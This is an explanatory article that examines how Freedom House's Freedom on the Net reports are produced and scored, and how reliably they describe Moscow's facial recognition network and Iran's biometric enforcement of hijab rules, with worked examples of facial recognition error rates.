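# Freedom House's Freedom on the Net reports on facial recognition in Russia and Iran

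## How Freedom on the Net country reports are made and scored

Freedom on the Net is a yearly assessment of internet freedom around the world. It is published by Freedom House, which *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) describes as a nonprofit dating from 1941 that works to advance democracy and human rights. Each edition consists of country reports and a global report. Each country report describes events in one country and scores it from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free). The global report is an essay with key findings from all the country reports. Freedom House ran a pilot in 2009 and launched the project in 2011, according to *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (Freedom House, 2025), the global report of the fifteenth edition. That edition covered 72 countries with 89 percent of the world's internet users.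 The next edition, introduced in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), covers 38 countries because Freedom House paused its coverage of the other 34.

Freedom on the Net is about the internet, but its reports on Russia and Iran also describe surveillance of people in the street. The main case in Russia is Moscow's camera network, which police have used to detain protesters and draft evaders. In Iran, it is the use of cameras and biometric identification (identification by bodily features such as the face) to enforce compulsory dress rules on women. The reliability of these passages depends partly on how Freedom House produces them.

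### From draft to publication

For editions before 2025, Freedom House staff invited at least one outside researcher or organization per country to write its report and trained them in the method, as Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* explains. The author wrote a full narrative report and proposed a score for every question. Authors then attended a ratings review meeting for their region, where participants critiqued the draft scores and adjusted them according to common coding guidelines. Staff then edited all the reports and reviewed all the scores again to keep them comparable across countries. Freedom House published the reports in the autumn.

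Freedom House mentions no separate fact-checking step in this account. Editors may well check facts as they work, but a reader cannot assume that anyone on the staff independently confirmed a particular arrest or the number of cameras in a city. The footnotes list the sources. In the full-length Russia report for 2024, the question on website blocking alone has 56 footnotes, which cite news agencies, newspapers and Roskomsvoboda, a Russian digital rights group. The country reports are mostly secondary sources, so a finding in them is about as strong as the article or investigation it cites.

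The procedure changed in 2025 after Freedom House lost funding. The US State Department had helped fund the project through a multiyear grant but ended it on March 4, 2025, according to Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025). After the wider cuts to US foreign aid, Freedom House laid off a large portion of its staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (2025). For that year's edition, the remaining staff researched and scored the countries themselves and wrote summaries of key developments instead of full narratives. They consulted independent experts on the scores for most countries and on the summaries for a subset.

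Experts from Russia took part in the 2025 edition and asked to remain anonymous. Freedom House names many of the other experts but does not assign them to countries, so readers cannot tell from its list whether an outsider reviewed the Iran scores or summary. Anonymity protects people who work under repressive governments, but it also prevents readers from judging the expertise of whoever wrote or checked a passage, which is one more reason to read the footnotes. Freedom House, whose funders in 2025 included the Dutch foreign ministry and Google, states that donors have no influence over the content.

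### The coverage period

Each edition covers twelve months, from June to the following May (June 2024 to May 2025 for the 2025 edition). Freedom House publishes each edition at least four months after that period ends. It released the 2023 edition on October 4, the 2024 edition on October 16, the 2025 edition on November 13 (TechRadar, *Global internet freedoms deteriorated (again) in 2025*, 2025), and the 2026 edition on October 22.

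Events from those intervening months can still enter a country report, labeled "after the coverage period", but they do not count toward the score. A score can therefore improve even if conditions worsen soon afterward. Freedom House's *Iran*, the country report for 2025, raised the score for government control over connectivity from 1 to 2 out of 6 because network disruptions had been milder than in previous years. In June 2025, shortly after the coverage period ended, the Iranian authorities imposed a near-total nationwide shutdown during the conflict with Israel. The report describes the shutdown but keeps the score at 2.

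An edition's year therefore does not reliably show when the events in it happened. An arrest in August 2023, for instance, falls in the coverage period of the 2024 edition, though the 2023 edition could already have mentioned it as an event after its own coverage period. Full-length reports also include events from earlier periods. Under the question on content removal, the 2024 Russia report lists fines from 2023 and 2024 together with much larger ones that Moscow courts imposed on Google and its parent company in 2021 and 2022.

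The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objected to this sort of mixing in *Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020). It accused Freedom on the Net of ideological bias and called the methodology opaque, giving as its example the conflation of past infringements with current practices. Freedom House usually gives the month of an event, so a careful reader can separate old events from new ones in the text. It is harder to tell how much an old event still affects a score.

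### Questions, points and a worked example

A country's score is the sum of its points on 21 questions in three parts. Part A covers obstacles to access, such as poor infrastructure, high prices and shutdowns. Part B covers limits on content, such as blocking, forced removal and propaganda. Part C covers violations of user rights, such as prosecution, surveillance and violence. A higher score means more freedom, and a country is rated Free at 70 or above, Partly Free at 40 to 69, and Not Free at 39 or below.

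| Part | Questions | Maximum points | Russia, 2025 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Obstacles to access | 5 | 25 | 10 | 8 |
| B. Limits on content | 8 | 35 | 4 | 4 |
| C. Violations of user rights | 8 | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 100 | 17 | 13 |

Freedom House gave Russia 17 points in the 2025 edition, well inside the Not Free range. Part A contributed 10 points: 5 of 6 for infrastructure, 2 of 3 for affordability, 2 of 6 for the government's control over connectivity, 1 of 6 for the diversity of service providers and 0 of 4 for the independence of regulators. Part B added 4: 2 for people's ability to organize online, 1 for the question on self-censorship and 1 for the diversity and reliability of information. Part C, which covers people's rights online, added only 3, one each from the questions on penalties for online activity, state surveillance, and intimidation or violence.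 Seven of the 17 points were for infrastructure and affordability, which measure how easily and cheaply Russians can get online.

Each question has several subquestions, nearly 100 in all, which tell researchers what to consider. The subquestions are not scored individually, and not all apply to every country. Freedom House refers to coding guidelines for turning the answers into points but does not print them alongside the checklist, so an outsider cannot recompute a score from the published material. This lends some support to ITIF's complaint about opacity.

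Editions before 2019 used the opposite scale. In Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018 Checklist of Questions* (2018), 0 was the best possible score and 100 the worst, with Not Free starting at 61. Freedom House inverted the scale in the 2019 edition to match *Freedom in the World*, its report on political rights and civil liberties, so a 2018 score of 70 would correspond to 30 today.

### What questions C5 and C6 cover

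Surveillance falls mainly under two questions in part C, each worth up to 6 points. C5 reads, "Does state surveillance of internet activities infringe on individuals' right to privacy?" The country reports use "users'" instead of "individuals'". For C6, researchers judge whether "monitoring and collection of user data by service providers and other technology companies" infringes on the same right.

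Both questions, and most of the guidance for them, are about what people do online. Under C5, researchers consider whether the state collects communications data in bulk, monitors public posts, intercepts private messages, searches people's devices or uses artificial intelligence for online surveillance. Under C6, they consider whether companies must store data about their users and whether the government can obtain it without a legal process. Neither question mentions cameras over metro turnstiles, which record people whether or not they have ever used the internet.

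Freedom House's methodology does not explain why street cameras nevertheless appear under these headings. The closest thing to an explanation is a subquestion in the older checklists. In Freedom House's *FOTN 2023 Methodology* (2023) and *Freedom on the Net 2024 Methodology Questions* (2024), the guidance to C5 includes whether "local authorities such as police departments surveil residents", and whether rules and judges restrain them if they do. The only technique mentioned is the IMSI catcher, a device that imitates a mobile phone mast to identify and locate nearby phones. But the subquestion is not limited to online activity, and a researcher could reasonably read it as covering police cameras. C6 could also apply, since its guidance includes whether the law protects people's rights over biometric information that "public or private entities" collect, such as a face template in a police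 database.

The checklist that Freedom House published on its methodology page with its account of the 2025 process omits the subquestion about police, but the 2025 Iran report still covers the tracking of women's phones with IMSI catchers under C5. Whether a report covers street surveillance thus seems to depend more on the judgment of authors and staff than on a fixed rule. Since no subquestion directly concerns cameras or facial recognition, a country report that does not mention them is weak evidence that the country does not use them, and comparisons between countries on this point are risky.

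The scores are even less useful for tracking the spread of cameras. In the 2025 edition, Russia scored 1 of 6 points on C5 and Iran scored 0, and both scored 0 on C6. Iran's score on these questions could not fall any further, whatever the authorities installed. The useful information on facial recognition is in the text of the reports.

### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to find out or confirm who the person is. The program locates the face and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Its designers train it to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. To compare two faces, the program calculates a similarity score from their templates. The score is never proof, because people look different in bad light or after ten years, and some strangers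 look alike. The operator therefore chooses a match threshold, and the program reports a match whenever the score is above it.

In one-to-one checking, the program compares a face with a single stored face to confirm a claimed identity. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it by looking at the screen. Some of the online age checks that Vesteinsson describes work in a similar way, with a user submitting an identity card and a photo of their face. (Other age checks only estimate how old a face looks, from signs such as wrinkles, and identify nobody.)

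One-to-many searching compares an unknown face with a set of stored faces. When police do this with live camera images, the set is usually a watchlist of wanted people. A passer-by who is not on the list should cause no alarm, and the system cannot name them. Police can also take a face from recorded footage, of a demonstration for example, and search for it in a much larger collection such as passport photos. This can identify someone nobody was looking for beforehand. The program typically returns a ranked list of similar faces, and an officer has to decide which, if any, is the right person.

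In one-to-many searching, false alarms become more likely as the watchlist grows, because the system compares each passer-by with every entry. Suppose the watchlist has *N* entries, and a person who isn't on it has a chance *f* of wrongly matching each entry. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm for that person is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is roughly *N* × *f* when the result is small.

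In a hypothetical example, a metro system scans 1,000,000 passengers in a day against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10 million comparisons. Each passenger then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance (10,000 ÷ 10,000,000) of setting off a false alarm, which adds up to about 1,000 false alarms over the day. If 50 people on the watchlist travel that day and the system recognizes 90 percent of them, it also produces 45 correct alarms. If police stopped everyone on the basis of the alarm alone, about one in 23 of the people they stopped would be someone they were looking for.

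The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more of the people on the list. If a stricter setting cut wrong matches to one in 100 million comparisons and the share of wanted people recognized to 70 percent (again, invented figures), the system would produce about 100 false alarms and 35 correct ones that day. About three in four alarms would still be wrong, and 15 wanted people would pass unnoticed instead of 5. An official claim that a system is "99.9 percent accurate" therefore means little without the size of the watchlist, the size of the crowd and the kind of error it refers to. If the claim meant one wrong match in every 1,000 comparisons, the average passenger in this metro would match ten strangers on the list.

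## Moscow's camera network in the Russia reports

Moscow's facial recognition system looks for particular people in images from cameras in streets, apartment building entrances and metro stations. The city began trials in 2017. Within two years officials called them a success and credited the system with the capture of more than 200 wanted criminals. In May 2019 they invited bids for software to cover up to 200,000 cameras, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

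Each full-length Freedom House report on Russia from 2021 on has a few sentences on Moscow's camera network, most of them about arrests. Most of what outsiders know about how it works comes from journalists, rights groups and court files.

### From camera to arrest

The cameras feed a central video store, the Unified Data Storage and Processing Center. According to *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*, by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors police detentions and runs a legal hotline, the mayor's website reported in May 2017 that the city had connected more than 3,500 cameras to the center, many of them at the entrances to residential buildings. By 2019, 16,000 officials, intelligence officers and police could view the network's footage, and it recorded 1.5 billion hours a year, Rudnitsky and Khrennikov (2019) reported for Bloomberg. With 200,000 cameras, that is more than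 20 hours a day per camera.

Moscow's Department of Information Technologies manages the surveillance program. By March 2020 the city had spent at least 3.3 billion rubles (about $50 million) on hardware, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Facial Recognition Over Privacy Claims* (2020). The face-matching software comes from several companies, including the Russian firms NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian. Freedom House's passages on the cameras do not name any supplier, though its account of arrests in 2022 cites a BBC Russian article about which algorithms the city uses.

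When a passer-by matches a face on the watchlist, the software alerts the police. The Reuters journalist Lena Masri describes one such case in *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech*. In May 2022, officers stopped Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, just after he entered a metro station on his way to an antiwar protest. They told him he was on a wanted list and that the metro's facial recognition system had flagged him because of his political activism. A little over a week earlier, he had stood alone in Pushkin Square with a poster calling for peace in Ukraine. After the metro stop, the police released him without charge within a few hours, then detained him again later that day.

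Police also search recorded footage of demonstrations. In some of the court cases Reuters examined, they had compared passport photos with images from city cameras to identify protesters. Such a search can lead to an arrest days or weeks after the event.

Much about the system remains unclear. Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia's opaque facial recognition surveillance system* summarizes a 2024 study of it by RKS Global, a digital rights group. The central store "presumably" covers all CCTV cameras and is connected to another system called PARSIV. The researchers criticize the "overall opacity" of the procedures and link it to police abuse of the database and a black market in data. Outsiders cannot estimate how many police stops result from false alarms.

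### How many cameras

Published counts of Moscow's facial recognition cameras differ widely. Freedom House reports that the city had 178,000 as of 2020, citing an article published that March by RBC, a Russian business news outlet. In a 2023 investigation, Reuters found 160,000 surveillance cameras in the city, at least 3,000 of them integrated with facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*.

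| Date | Cameras | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Over 3,500 | Connected to the central store | OVD-Info, from the mayor's website |
| October 2019 | Up to 200,000 | Whole public and private network | Rudnitsky and Khrennikov |
| March 2020 | Over 105,000 | Fitted with facial recognition | The Moscow Times |
| 2020 | 178,000 | With facial recognition | Freedom House, from RBC |
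| 2023 | 160,000 | All surveillance cameras | Biometric Update, from Reuters |
| 2023 | At least 3,000 | Integrated with facial recognition | Biometric Update, from Reuters |

The gap between 178,000 and 3,000 is too large to reflect growth or decline in the network. The figures may differ because "with facial recognition" can describe either a camera whose live images the software checks against a watchlist or any camera whose recordings police can search afterward. Neither Freedom House nor Biometric Update defines the phrase. The safest conclusion is that Moscow has well over 100,000 cameras and that the number under live facial recognition is uncertain.

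### What each edition reports

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* covers June 2019 to May 2020, which includes the mass protests in Moscow over the exclusion of independent candidates from city elections. Its response to question B8, on people's ability to organize online, describes how the authorities disrupted internet service and arrested online activists and journalists, but does not mention cameras.

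In the 2021 report (June 2020 to May 2021), facial recognition appears under C5, the question on state surveillance. Freedom House reports that the government used security cameras to track COVID-19 patients, citing a France 24 report from March 2020, before the coverage period began. Patients in Moscow also had to install an app and send selfies through it when asked, to prove they were at home. Ignoring a request for an hour almost always led to a fine of 4,000 rubles ($52). The same passage describes the arrest of the activist Mikhail Shulman at a metro entrance during the January 2021 protests, citing the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda.

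The 2022 report (June 2021 to May 2022) has the most detail on individual arrests. Under C5, Freedom House gives the RBC figure for Moscow and an Interior Ministry figure, reported by the state news agency TASS, of more than 5,000 cameras in the rest of the country. It then describes the detention of two municipal deputies in July 2021, again citing Roskomsvoboda, and mass detentions in the metro on Russia Day, June 12, 2022. The passage does not mention that the holiday fell after the coverage period ended.

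Freedom House's *Russia* for 2023, which covers June 2022 to May 2023, repeats the camera counts, including a plan to add 9,000 cameras in Moscow in 2021, but does not state whether the city carried out the plan. It mentions Russia Day under both B8 and C5. The new item is a sentence about draft evaders under C5, which cites Human Rights Watch.

Both reports misstate the Russia Day figures. Under C5, Freedom House wrote that the metro's system had identified all 67 people whom police detained. *Dozens Detained Using Moscow's Facial Recognition Tech on Russia Day* (The Moscow Times, 2022) says that OVD-Info counted at least 67 detentions across the city, 43 of them in the metro with facial recognition. Another 19 people were detained over antiwar pickets. Freedom House also gives the figure of 43, but as the number of detainees whom the system identified as protesters. The correct figure for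 facial recognition detentions is therefore 43, about a third lower than the reports' 67.

In the 2024 report (June 2023 to May 2024), C5 no longer mentions the Moscow camera count, Russia Day or the draft evaders. The report still includes the 5,000 cameras outside Moscow and adds a leaked plan by the presidential administration for a single nationwide video surveillance system, citing Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile. Under B8, it reports that police detained at least 15 people identified through facial recognition after the funeral of the opposition leader Aleksey Navalny on March 1, 2024. That figure has no footnote of its own. The nearest footnotes cite a Meduza article about the detentions and an OVD-Info post that cannot be the source because it is dated the day before the funeral.

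The 2025 report, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), is abridged and does not mention facial recognition.

None of this changed Russia's score on C5, which was 1 out of 6 in every edition from 2020 to 2025. The score on C6, which covers data that companies collect, fell from 1 to 0 in 2024. Freedom House attributed that drop to new rules on location data from taxi companies and telecommunications operators.

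### Arrests of protesters

The best evidence on how police use the system against protesters comes from the more than 2,000 court cases that Reuters reviewed for its 2023 investigation, as Masri reports. Most of the people in these cases had been detained in 2021 after joining antigovernment demonstrations, many in support of Navalny. In most of the cases that relied on surveillance, officials used footage from the Department of Information Technologies. Defendants appealed 153 guilty outcomes, about 90 percent of which stood.

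These files do not show how often police used facial recognition. Reuters found that several mention an algorithm directly, but an officer can also recognize someone in a video without software. Police may also have run a face search without recording it in the file. OVD-Info compared case materials and court rulings with detainees' testimony and concluded that the authorities conceal the use of facial recognition in such cases. The number of files that mention it is probably well below the number of cases in which police used it.

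The two municipal deputies in the 2022 report were part of the same wave of cases. Police detained Yulia Shcherbakova in front of her building and accused her, falsely according to Freedom House, of having attended a pro-Navalny rally. Vladimir Zalishchak had been at the protest to support demonstrators and spent 15 days in detention. Freedom House's only source for each case is Roskomsvoboda's website, and Roskomsvoboda has a position on facial recognition.

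In 2022 police also began to stop people before they could protest. On Russia Day, officers told some of those they detained in the metro that there had been an alert for them, and released them by late evening without charge. International Press Institute's *Russia* reported that those stopped that day included Pyotr Ivanov, a journalist for the independent outlet SOTA who was passing through Moscow on his way to St. Petersburg. The Moscow Times' *Dozens of Moscow Metro Passengers Detained on Russia Flag Day* (2022) reported that police detained 33 activists and journalists across the metro on Flag Day, August 22, and that OVD-Info attributed some of these detentions to facial recognition.

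Biometric Update reports that OVD-Info counted 141 such preventive detentions in 2022. If that total includes the 43 from Russia Day, they make up almost a third of it. The count depends on people contacting OVD-Info or otherwise making their detention public, so it is a minimum.

Some people were stopped repeatedly. The journalist and activist Yekaterina Maksimova said in the Associated Press's *The cyber gulag* (2023) that police had detained her five times in a year because of the metro's cameras. Officers told her that the cameras had "reacted" to her, but they often seemed not to know why, and they let her go after a few hours. She had been arrested in 2019 after a demonstration and in 2020 over her environmental activism, and she suspected that she was in "some kind of a database". If she was right, the software worked as intended each time, and more accurate matching would not have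 prevented the stops while she remained on the list.

### Official justifications and the law

Officials justify the system by saying it catches criminals. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* reports that, by the authorities' own count, the metro's cameras detected 221 people on a list of wanted criminal suspects in July 2021. The count does not include false alarms or show how many of the 221 the police arrested. In a 2020 survey by the Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, about half of Muscovites approved of the technology, according to the journalist Umberto Bacchi. The Department of Information Technologies told him that giving outsiders access to the footage was a crime and that it worked with the security forces to monitor for illegal access.

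Russia has no law specifically on police use of facial recognition. Biometric Update, citing the RKS Global study, reports that the authorities rely instead on exemptions in existing laws. Activist Alena Popova and opposition politician Vladimir Milov tried to have the technology banned at protests and other mass events, but a Moscow court ruled in March 2020 that the system did not violate citizens' privacy.

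The European Court of Human Rights came to a different conclusion in its July 4, 2023 judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia*. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin had traveled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for taking part in peaceful protests. Police found images of this on a public Telegram channel. They arrested him in the metro a week after the protest, and a court fined him 20,000 rubles for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object".

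Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The court nevertheless accepted that they had used it, first to identify him from the Telegram images and then to locate him in the metro. It inferred this from how quickly police had identified him from pictures on the internet, the lack of any other explanation from the Russian government, and public reports of many similar cases.

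The court unanimously found violations of Articles 8 (private life) and 10 (freedom of expression) of the European Convention on Human Rights. It strongly doubted the legal basis, since Russian law allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice" without clear limits or safeguards. But it decided the case on proportionality, holding that such an intrusive measure was not necessary in a democratic society because Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody.

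The judgment had little practical effect in Russia. The Council of Europe had expelled the country in March 2022, and that June the Russian parliament passed a law invalidating the court's decisions made after March 15, 2022, as Freedom House explains in the 2024 report. Freedom House does not mention the judgment in that report's passages on facial recognition under B8 and C5, although it came within the coverage period and would have been a stronger source than a news article.

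### Draft evaders

The evidence on draft evaders is much thinner. It begins with the partial mobilization that President Vladimir Putin ordered on September 21, 2022, to call up reservists for the war in Ukraine. In its 2023 report, Freedom House wrote that the Moscow authorities had since that month used facial recognition to find and detain "conscripts trying to avoid mobilization", with at least seven arrests. (The mobilization was for reservists. Conscripts are young men whom Russia calls up separately for compulsory service.)

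The figure of seven arrests comes from Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022), which credits BBC Russian and some Telegram channels. According to these reports, the system had flagged the men to the police as "draft dodgers". The article was published in late October 2022 and covered detentions over the previous month. Freedom House repeated the figure a year later in a report on the twelve months to May 2023, where a reader could easily take it for the total for the whole period.

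In April 2023 Moscow's military commissar, Maxim Loktev, announced a similar use for ordinary conscription, saying that the city's video surveillance would help establish where conscripts were living. Freedom House does not mention this under C5, but it describes a planned state database of people liable for military service under C4, the question on anonymity and encryption. The database was to include addresses, jobs, cars and health records. It could supply names for a watchlist, but Freedom House gives no evidence that anyone had connected it to the cameras.

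Police therefore probably used the system to find draft evaders, since several reports describe this and the same watchlist mechanism works for any group. The scale is unknown. The country reports don't show whether seven detentions in a month were a trial, a handful of chance matches or the visible part of a larger campaign.

### Expansion beyond Moscow

Moscow served as a model for other cities. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Expands Facial Recognition Despite Privacy Concerns* (2020) cites a September 2020 report in the newspaper Kommersant on plans for facial recognition cameras in public spaces and apartment entrances in ten pilot cities. It also reports that Moscow planned to add cameras in trams and on a quarter of its underground trains. Worldcrunch's undated *Russia's Boom In Facial Recognition Cameras To Crack Down On Dissent* reports that facial recognition had spread to 62 regions,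 up from five two years before, and that authorities shared information across regions.

*Surveillance of the population*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a February 2025 Moscow Times report that St. Petersburg would introduce software to recognize people's ethnicity on its cameras. It also cites an article from the investigative outlet The Insider, according to which the city was rolling out cameras allegedly capable of this by August.

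## Biometric enforcement of dress rules in the Iran reports

In Moscow, the system mostly looks for people whose faces are already on a watchlist. Iranian authorities who want to punish a woman for going without a headscarf, by contrast, have already seen the offense and need to identify her, which they can do through her car, her phone, an informant or her face. Freedom House has mentioned facial recognition for this purpose since its 2023 report on Iran, but on weaker evidence than it had for Moscow.

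### The dress rule and the official announcements

Iranian law has required women to cover their hair in public since 1983. Under a note to Article 638 of the penal code, a woman who appears in public without "religious hijab" faces ten days to two months in prison or a fine. For decades the morality police enforced the rule by stopping women in the street.

The plan to use facial recognition against women who broke the dress rules became public in late summer 2022, when Mohammad Saleh Hashemi Golpayegani, the secretary of the state body for promoting virtue and preventing vice, described it in an interview. The Guardian reported this on September 5 and linked it to a decree on women's clothing that President Ebrahim Raisi had signed on August 15. Iran already had pictures to search because it had been issuing biometric identity cards, which store an image of the holder's face, since 2015.

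Less than two weeks after the Guardian's article, Jina Mahsa Amini, a Kurdish woman, died in custody. According to Freedom House's 2023 report, the morality police had arrested her in Tehran for allegedly wearing her hijab improperly. Her death set off the nationwide "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests, and many women stopped covering their hair.

On April 8, 2023, the police announced that they would use "smart" cameras in public places to identify unveiled women and would send them warnings by text message. The campaign began a week later. In mid-June a police spokesman gave the first results, which Amnesty International published in English: almost one million text warnings about women unveiled in cars (about 16,000 a day), 133,174 messages ordering owners to take their vehicles off the road temporarily, and 2,000 confiscated cars. All of these figures concern vehicles, which the police can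 trace without facial recognition.

The Hijab and Chastity Bill of 2023 would have gone further, introducing fines, prison, travel restrictions, limits on access to bank accounts and bans on online activity. It also instructed the police to build artificial intelligence systems that identify offenders through fixed and mobile cameras. Parliament approved the bill in September 2023, but the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, sent it back, as Freedom House notes in *Freedom in the World*. The council accepted a revised version a year later. In December 2024, shortly before the law was due to take effect, the Supreme National Security Council halted it. The penal code therefore remained in force, and the practice of sending warnings and impounding cars, which predated the parliamentary vote, continued.

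### How the authorities can identify a woman

To enforce dress rules by camera, an officer, an informant or image-analysis software first has to detect that a woman's hair is uncovered, which is possible without knowing who she is. The authorities then have to identify her.

| Method | What the authorities collect | Where they look it up | Facial recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number plates | Photo of a car | Vehicle register | No |
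| Nazer reports | Plate, place and time, entered by a user | Vehicle register | No |
| Phone identification | Identity number of a SIM card | Subscriber records | No |
| National face search | Photo of a stranger's face | National identity database | Yes |
| Face recognition at a gate | Photo of a person entering | Students or staff of one institution | Yes |

A roadside camera photographs a car, and software reads its number plate. The police look up the owner and text them a warning, and they can impound the car if an unveiled woman is seen in it again. The warning goes to the owner regardless of who was driving or unveiled, so a father or husband may receive one about a woman the police have not identified.

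Nazer, a police app, relies on people instead of cameras to spot unveiled women in vehicles. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 that police officers and approved members of the public can use the app to report a woman by entering the place, the time and the license plate. The app flags the car to the police, and the owner gets a text message. Later versions also covered taxis, ambulances and public transport.

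The authorities can identify a woman on foot through her phone. Phones near an IMSI catcher connect to it and reveal the identity number on their SIM cards. The authorities can match that number to a name because, as Freedom House explains in the 2024 report, buyers of SIM cards in Iran have to show identity documents. But an IMSI catcher on a busy street picks up everyone's phone, so the operator still needs an officer or a camera to work out which signal belongs to the woman without a headscarf. The communications regulator can also track phones by location without any device in the street, using software called SIAM that is installed on the networks of Iranian internet providers.

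A national face search needs no car or phone. The authorities would compare a camera image of a stranger with the photos in the identity database, which is one-to-many searching on a very large scale. If the database held 60 million faces and the software wrongly matched two strangers once in 10 million comparisons, the invented rate used earlier for a metro system, each search would produce about six wrong matches on average, in addition to the right woman if the software found her. An officer could narrow these down by age or home city. That may be worth the effort to identify a protest leader, but it would hardly be worth it for thousands of passers-by every day.

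The same technology is far more practical at a gate. A university with 10,000 students only has to search 10,000 faces. At the same error rate, that gives one wrong match in about 1,000 searches. People also walk up to the camera one at a time, in good light. If they show a student card as well, a one-to-one check is enough.

### What each edition reports

The 2022 edition's coverage period ended in May 2022, before Golpayegani's interview, Amini's death and the protests. In that edition, Iran scored 1 out of 6 on question C5, which is about state surveillance.

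In the 2023 report, Freedom House lowered that score to 0 because of the interception of phone data, access to encrypted communications and the tracking of phones, all of which The Intercept and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had investigated. Further down under C5, Freedom House wrote that "reports emerged" during the protests that the authorities were using facial recognition to identify protesters, "specifically women violating the country's hijab laws".

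The footnote to that sentence cites only a January 2023 Wired article, "Iran Says Face Recognition Will ID Women Breaking Hijab Laws", whose headline describes a plan. The article did include some evidence of actual use, mainly a researcher's account of women who had received citations by post without having met an officer. But the authorities could also have identified these women through number plates or informants, so Freedom House's wording is stronger than the article supports.

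Freedom House added under C5 that "several investigations" had found that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, had bought facial recognition technology from Tiandy, a Chinese company. It cites only the same Wired article for this. A purchase would not show where the Guards installed the technology or whether they used it to enforce dress rules for women.

Freedom House does not mention the police campaign of April 2023 under C5 in either the 2023 or the 2024 report, although the campaign fell within the coverage period. It was the best-documented use of cameras against unveiled women, with figures from the police. C5's focus on the internet does not explain the omission, since that focus would also exclude facial recognition on the street.

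The 2024 report repeats the sentences on protesters and Tiandy, with the same source, and changes only the sentence on the future. In 2023, Freedom House predicted, without a footnote, that the Hijab and Chastity Bill would "likely" increase social media monitoring or facial recognition of women who appear unveiled online. In 2024, it wrote that, "according to reports", the authorities planned to use more facial recognition on these women to enforce the bill. The footnote cites the Guardian article of September 2022, which predates the bill by about ten months and concerns women in public places, particularly on public transport, so it cannot support a claim about how the authorities would enforce the bill online.

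Freedom House makes a more serious error about the bill itself. It lists the bill among the year's key developments as "enacted" in September 2023, and under C3, on penalties for online activity, it describes arrests "following the implementation" of the bill. Its example is Sadiqeh Vasmaghi, an academic who was sentenced to a year in prison in March 2024 after posting a video of herself without a hijab. The bill was not in force then, so it could not have been the legal basis for her sentence. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* described the September vote correctly.

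Better sources were available by 2024. Under C6, which covers data that companies collect, Freedom House describes a planned "Lifestyle Assessment System" that would gather personal information from government bodies. One of its two sources for this is *The Internet in the Women, Life, Freedom Era* (2024), which the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung published with the Miaan Group, an Iranian digital rights organization. The same publication has sections on facial recognition and on Nazer, but Freedom House used neither under C5 or C6. Filterwatch (2024), Miaan's project on internet controls in Iran, wrote in July that the authorities were "developing" Nazer and facial recognition systems to monitor compliance. This is more cautious than Freedom House's account, which said the systems were in use during the 2022 protests.

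Freedom House does not mention facial recognition in its abridged 2025 report. Under C5, it reports that the authorities in Isfahan used phone surveillance devices called IMSI catchers to identify women and track their locations as part of a wider effort to enforce the hijab rules. The main source is an April 2025 Filterwatch investigation by Solmaz Eikder, which also mentions surveillance cameras in its title.

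Freedom House cites the UN mission's report in the same footnote and a Guardian article headlined "Drones, informers and apps" in the next. These sources mention facial recognition, Nazer and the use of drones, none of which Freedom House names in its summary. The omission may just reflect limited space in an abridged report. It is not a sign that the authorities had stopped using facial recognition or that Freedom House had changed its mind about the earlier claim.

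Vesteinsson attributes Iran's decline in the 2026 edition to the repression of protests and to extreme censorship during the war. Iran's C5 score was already 0, so it cannot have contributed to the decline.

Freedom House also describes women's cases outside C5. Its 2023 report includes the arrests of Donya Rad, who had shared a photo of herself eating in public without a hijab, and of the actress Taraneh Alidoosti, who had posted an unveiled picture with the protest slogan. The 2024 report includes the flogging of Roya Heshmati, who received 74 lashes, reportedly over a social media post. The 2025 report includes the case of a woman who received 50 lashes after posting a photo of herself with uncovered hair. The police would probably not have needed facial recognition to find women who had published the pictures themselves. In these passages, Freedom House doesn't name any woman whom the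 police identified that way.

### The dispute over street facial recognition

The UN mission provides the most specific evidence that Iran uses facial recognition to enforce its dress rules. It reported in March 2025 that the authorities had installed the software at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran to monitor women's compliance. The Human Rights Council set up the mission in November 2022 to investigate abuses connected with the protests. Iran did not let it into the country, so it relied on testimony, documents and digital material. Its finding concerns one entrance, a setting where facial recognition works comparatively well, and does not establish that cameras elsewhere in Tehran can identify a woman walking past.

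Campaigners and diplomats have since drawn more attention to the link between universities and facial recognition. Raaznet's *Surveillance, Interception and Censorship in UN Human Rights report on Iran* points to a General Assembly resolution that mentions hijab, facial recognition and universities in one paragraph, and says this is the first time the assembly has done so. In Raaznet's view, the paragraph documents a structural relationship between the hijab policy and surveillance technology. But the General Assembly does not carry out technical investigations, and its members may have relied on the mission. The resolution shows that many governments took the finding seriously, but it does not independently confirm it.

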